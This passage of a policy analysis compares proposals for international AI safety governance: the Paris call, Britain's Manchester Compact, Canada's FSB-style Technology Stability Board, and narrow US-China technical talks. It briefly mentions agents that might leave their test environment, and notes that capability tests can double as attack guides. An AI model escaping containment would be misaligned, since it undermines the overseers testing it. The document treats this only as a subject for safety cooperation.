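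Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron told a UN summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government had signed. RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he also wanted countries to make agreement with the principles a condition of market access. This would give companies that hadn't signed a reason to do so, and the American labs that have signed would have little basis for objecting to a condition they had already accepted. But the EU would need to write the condition into law, and "standards set by competent national authorities" means little for a lab in a country whose government has set none.

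### Britain's Manchester Compact

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on November 27–28, 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits from the technology. The AI Security Institute will propose technical standards.

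A Politico report, carried in Greek by enikos.gr, describes a two-stage plan. The first stage would be an agreement on standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One person familiar with the British government's discussions spoke of building a "coalition of the willing", presumably so that the project could continue if Washington refused.

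The main argument for using the G20 is that it includes both large hosts, the United States and China. Their membership may also make the compact weak, since the group works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. A smaller coalition could agree on stricter terms, but it would probably leave out these two countries, whose labs matter most.

The timing is also awkward, because Burnham himself told members of parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. The first stage is therefore the more useful part of the plan. If the labs and several governments accepted the same tests by mid-2027, regulators such as the EU's AI Office could use them immediately, whatever the outcome in Manchester. A Labour member of parliament told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20, so publishing a short list of those tests would be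 a good start.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he used to chair. The G20 set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers in the financial system and coordinate national rules. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

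Carney has said that the United States, China, France and Canada must work together, according to Yeni Safak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. In September, Canada and 19 other countries signed a UN statement calling for talks on an institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). But on December 3, Solomon would not confirm that the global safety board would be created, saying only that Canada was "working with our allies" (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

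The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an attractive model because the United States and China both belong to it. The two countries could accept a similar body partly because the FSB can't order its members to do anything. Members agree to follow international standards and to be reviewed by other members, but the FSB has no power to fine a country or a bank. Its June 2026 guidelines on AI in finance are non-binding, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In November, the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) acknowledged that progress on cheaper and faster international payments depends on what national authorities do.

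The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has been tougher on outsiders than on its members. In 2011 it publicly listed Libya and Venezuela as jurisdictions that had refused to cooperate on financial standards. Powerful members can be late without much consequence. For example, the United States missed the January 2023 date for the last part of the Basel III bank rules by years.

The bigger problem in copying the Financial Stability Board is that some governments have no regulator to send that could enforce an AI standard. The board's members send central banks, finance ministries and regulators that already have power over banks, so they can go on to enforce the standards they agree on. On AI, the United States would have to send officials from a testing centre that can't punish a lab, and Canada has no frontier AI regulator to send.

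Solomon wants Canada's proposed board to test models before release, whereas the FSB never inspects banks. To run these tests, the board would need the labs' permission or a national law that compelled them to cooperate. American labs might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris call, but the US government may object to a foreign body examining models with military uses.

| Plan | Who would join | What would bind them | How members could hold a host to it |
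|---|---|---|---|
| EU's global agreement | As many countries as possible, through the G7, G20 and UN | Undecided | The EU can act only against labs that sell in its market |
| Paris call | 18 heads of state and government by late November, plus companies | A declaration without penalties | Market access, if Macron's idea became law |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, or those of its members that are willing | A political promise and technical standards | Public criticism; companies would mostly police the first standards |
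| Technology Stability Board | Canada and its allies, with the United States and China if they accept | Probably nothing legal, if it follows the FSB | Reviews by other members and published findings |

None of these plans yet penalizes a host that supervises its labs badly. Canada's board would be the easiest to strengthen, because it could publish country assessments like those aviation regulators use and let each member decide how to respond to a bad one. Carney should settle the question of penalties before inviting Washington and Beijing, since both would use their membership to keep the assessments mild.

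### Trump's objections and the case for narrow talks

Trump rejects most of this. He told the UN in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen, hours before he met Xi, he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He believes that whoever leads in AI will win a decisive advantage, and that rules would slow American companies.

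If the United States and China both promised to limit their models and nobody could check, a country that kept its word would fall behind one that didn't. American labs are exposed to journalists, courts and whistleblowers, so the United States would find it harder to cheat than China would. Anyone who wants a binding agreement has to explain how inspectors would detect a secret training run in either country, and no current proposal does so in any detail.

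But the argument applies only to promises that would slow a country's AI labs. Warning China about a runaway agent doesn't slow any American lab, and neither does agreeing on how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus. The Trump administration itself accepts this, as its proposal for the incident channel shows.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, recommend that American and Chinese technical experts limit their talks to cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and unreliable models, and compare ways of testing for these dangers. Neither side would have to make binding commitments or match the other's policies. The experts would leave out chip controls and access to American models so that a trade dispute wouldn't end the talks. They could later expand the talks into a network of officials from many countries.

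This is the most realistic plan available, but it has two weaknesses. First, some tests are sensitive, because a good method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid also shows people how to attack one. The experts would have to start with safer subjects, such as how to stop an agent from leaving its test environment. Second, it is hard to keep the dispute over chips out of the talks for long. China's government objects strongly to the export controls and could suspend the talks in protest at the next round of controls.

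Other governments have little influence over whether the talks survive, but they can ask to benefit from them. Britain, Canada and the EU could ask the United States and China to also send their alerts to any state whose systems a model has attacked. They could offer testers from their institutes for the technical sessions, and ask both sides to send a practice alert every month and publish how long the reply took.
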